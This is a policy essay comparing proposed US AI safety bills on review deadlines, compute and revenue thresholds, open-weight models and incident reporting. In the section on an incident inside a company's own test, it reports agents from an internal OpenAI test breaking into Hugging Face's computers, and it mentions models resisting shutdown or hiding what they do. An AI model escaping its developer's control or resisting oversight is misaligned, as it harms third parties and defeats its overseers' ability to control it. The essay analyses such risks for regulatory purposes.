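It makes sense to let a developer go ahead when the government misses its deadline, because otherwise an understaffed or hostile agency could block a model by doing nothing. But Khan points out that the agency's capacity limits how strong a review with this rule can be. If developers submitted 50 models and modifications a year and each review took 30 days, the NSA would have about four under way at any time, or eight if it extended them all. If it had enough staff for only three, it would soon let models through unexamined.

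Deadlines can also make reviewers careless. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before its deadlines with drugs it approved at other times. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were about five times higher for the drugs approved just before a deadline. Few drugs were withdrawn, and the FDA disputed some of the data, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. A sensible precaution would be to let the NSA clear simple cases early and keep the full 60 days for difficult ones.

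American law requires companies planning a large merger to notify the government and usually wait 30 days. Officials ask for more information in roughly 2% of cases, which extends the wait until the companies supply it. To stop a merger, officials generally have to persuade a judge. They can handle well over a thousand notifications a year because most are easy to review. AI reviews might not divide so neatly into easy and hard cases, since a new frontier model can be difficult to assess in every area at once.

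How early a law can act depends heavily on whether the government or the company has to go to court first. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft by the Republican senators Thune and Cruz and the Democrat Klobuchar would have let the government block a release and the company challenge the decision afterward. Anthropic's draft requires the government to convince a judge before it can stop anything. A judge can issue a temporary order within a day or two, so this need not cause much delay when the evidence is strong. But the model would stay in use if the evidence were incomplete, as it usually is with early warnings.

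The draft sets a high bar for that evidence. It must show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use, and would override some state laws.

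Anthropic has an interest in these provisions because the government had forced it to withdraw its best models four months earlier. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would first have had to show a judge specific evidence. That would have been a better process than the one in June, but the company would also gain from a standard that the government could rarely meet. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. A legislator could keep the judge and the outside evaluators but lower the standard of evidence, for instance by letting the judge order a short suspension on reasonable suspicion.

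### A gain without more training compute

Developers can now make a model much more capable with little extra training, or by letting it work longer. The Kill Switch Act would cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at American cloud prices. If an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $2 an hour, training with 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, so the threshold is about 7 × 10^25 operations, between the EU's and California's. If the rental price halved, the threshold would double to 1.4 × 10^26 operations, even as developers learned to get more from each one.

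For the bill to apply, a company must also have at least $500 million in annual revenue from the technology, so a cheap but dangerous model from a small company would meet neither requirement. The department could correct this in its yearly update, but models might improve a great deal between updates.

The American AI Security Act depends on what counts as a substantial modification. The improved version of Mythos Preview might qualify even though its name had not changed. Giving the same model a larger token budget probably would not qualify unless the regulations included it, because it does not change the model itself.

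Warner's bill comes closest to solving this problem on paper. It defines a frontier model as one that performs well at seriously dangerous tasks or could do so after modification (Sen. Warner's office, 2026). But almost any capable model might become dangerous after enough modification, and a developer needs to know before testing whether the law applies to it. Lawmakers may do better to use revenue and computing power to decide which companies must run tests, and the test results to decide what those companies must do next. Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, also asked for capability-based rules limited to the handful of companies developing the most capable systems in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026).

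Regular reviews of each developer, as in Anthropic's draft, would catch improvements that did not come with a new release, but the reviews would have to be frequent. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks that models can handle was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 2.4-fold between reviews held six months apart.

### An incident inside a company's own test

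The break-in at Hugging Face began during an internal OpenAI test involving an unreleased model. The Kill Switch Act counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its faults. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might therefore exclude this breach, and that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties.

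The sponsors cited the breach when they announced the bill on 23 July. But the posted draft was dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026). The drafters had probably not considered a test that escaped.

A lawyer could argue that the bill covers the breach anyway. It defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the environment was no longer controlled once the agents reached another company's computers. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could say the whole exercise was a structured test. Even if the government won that argument, the unreleased model might fall outside the law because nobody outside OpenAI could use it.

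Some exclusion for tests makes sense because testers try to provoke a model into resisting shutdown or hiding what it is doing. If every success counted as an incident, companies would have a reason to test less. Congress could exclude only tests whose effects stay inside the developer's own systems, and cover models in internal use.

The other proposals don't deal with this case much better. The American AI Security Act's review would come before release, but that may be months after a model's first dangerous test. Anthropic's draft makes a model escaping its developer's control a ground for suspension and requires reports of major incidents, but the Hugging Face attack caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Lehane supports a duty to notify an organization promptly if a model breaks into its systems during development or evaluation. This duty fits the July incident almost exactly and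 would help a victim limit the damage, but it would not stop the test. The AI Incident Reporting Act's seven-day deadline could also bring the incident to the government's attention if the department's definition covered internal models.

### An open-weight release

If a dangerous model were open-weight, the Kill Switch Act would let officials stop the developer's own service but not the copies people had downloaded. The bill applies to companies that offer a system through a hosted service or something similar, so it might not cover a company that only published a model's files. The department could change this in its yearly update, since it must consider how developers make their weights available. But requiring developers to be able to shut down every copy would in effect ban large open-weight models, and Congress should probably make that decision itself.

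A review before release is the only one of these designs that works for open-weight models, and what happens when a review is late matters much more for them. If the NSA misses its deadline, the government may still be able to use another power to stop a model that runs on the developer's computers, but it can't stop an open-weight model that has already been released. Congress could require open-weight developers to wait for an answer even after the deadline, and let a judge order the release if the agency delayed without good reason. This would burden open-weight developers more than their competitors, so it should apply only to models whose test results already show a serious danger.

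Lehane, of OpenAI, argues that frontier rules should not become a policy on open weights, because most open models compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier. He is right about most of them today, but AISI expects open-weight models to match the hacking ability of OpenAI's Astra models in 2027. OpenAI sells access to closed models and might gain from rules that treated open and closed models alike, so its position is not simply self-interested.

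American law would have little power over a Chinese developer that published its weights from China. Gottheimer's companion bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices. The ban might protect federal data, but it would not stop a criminal elsewhere from downloading such a model and attacking an American hospital. To protect itself, the hospital needs patched software and working backups before the model comes out.
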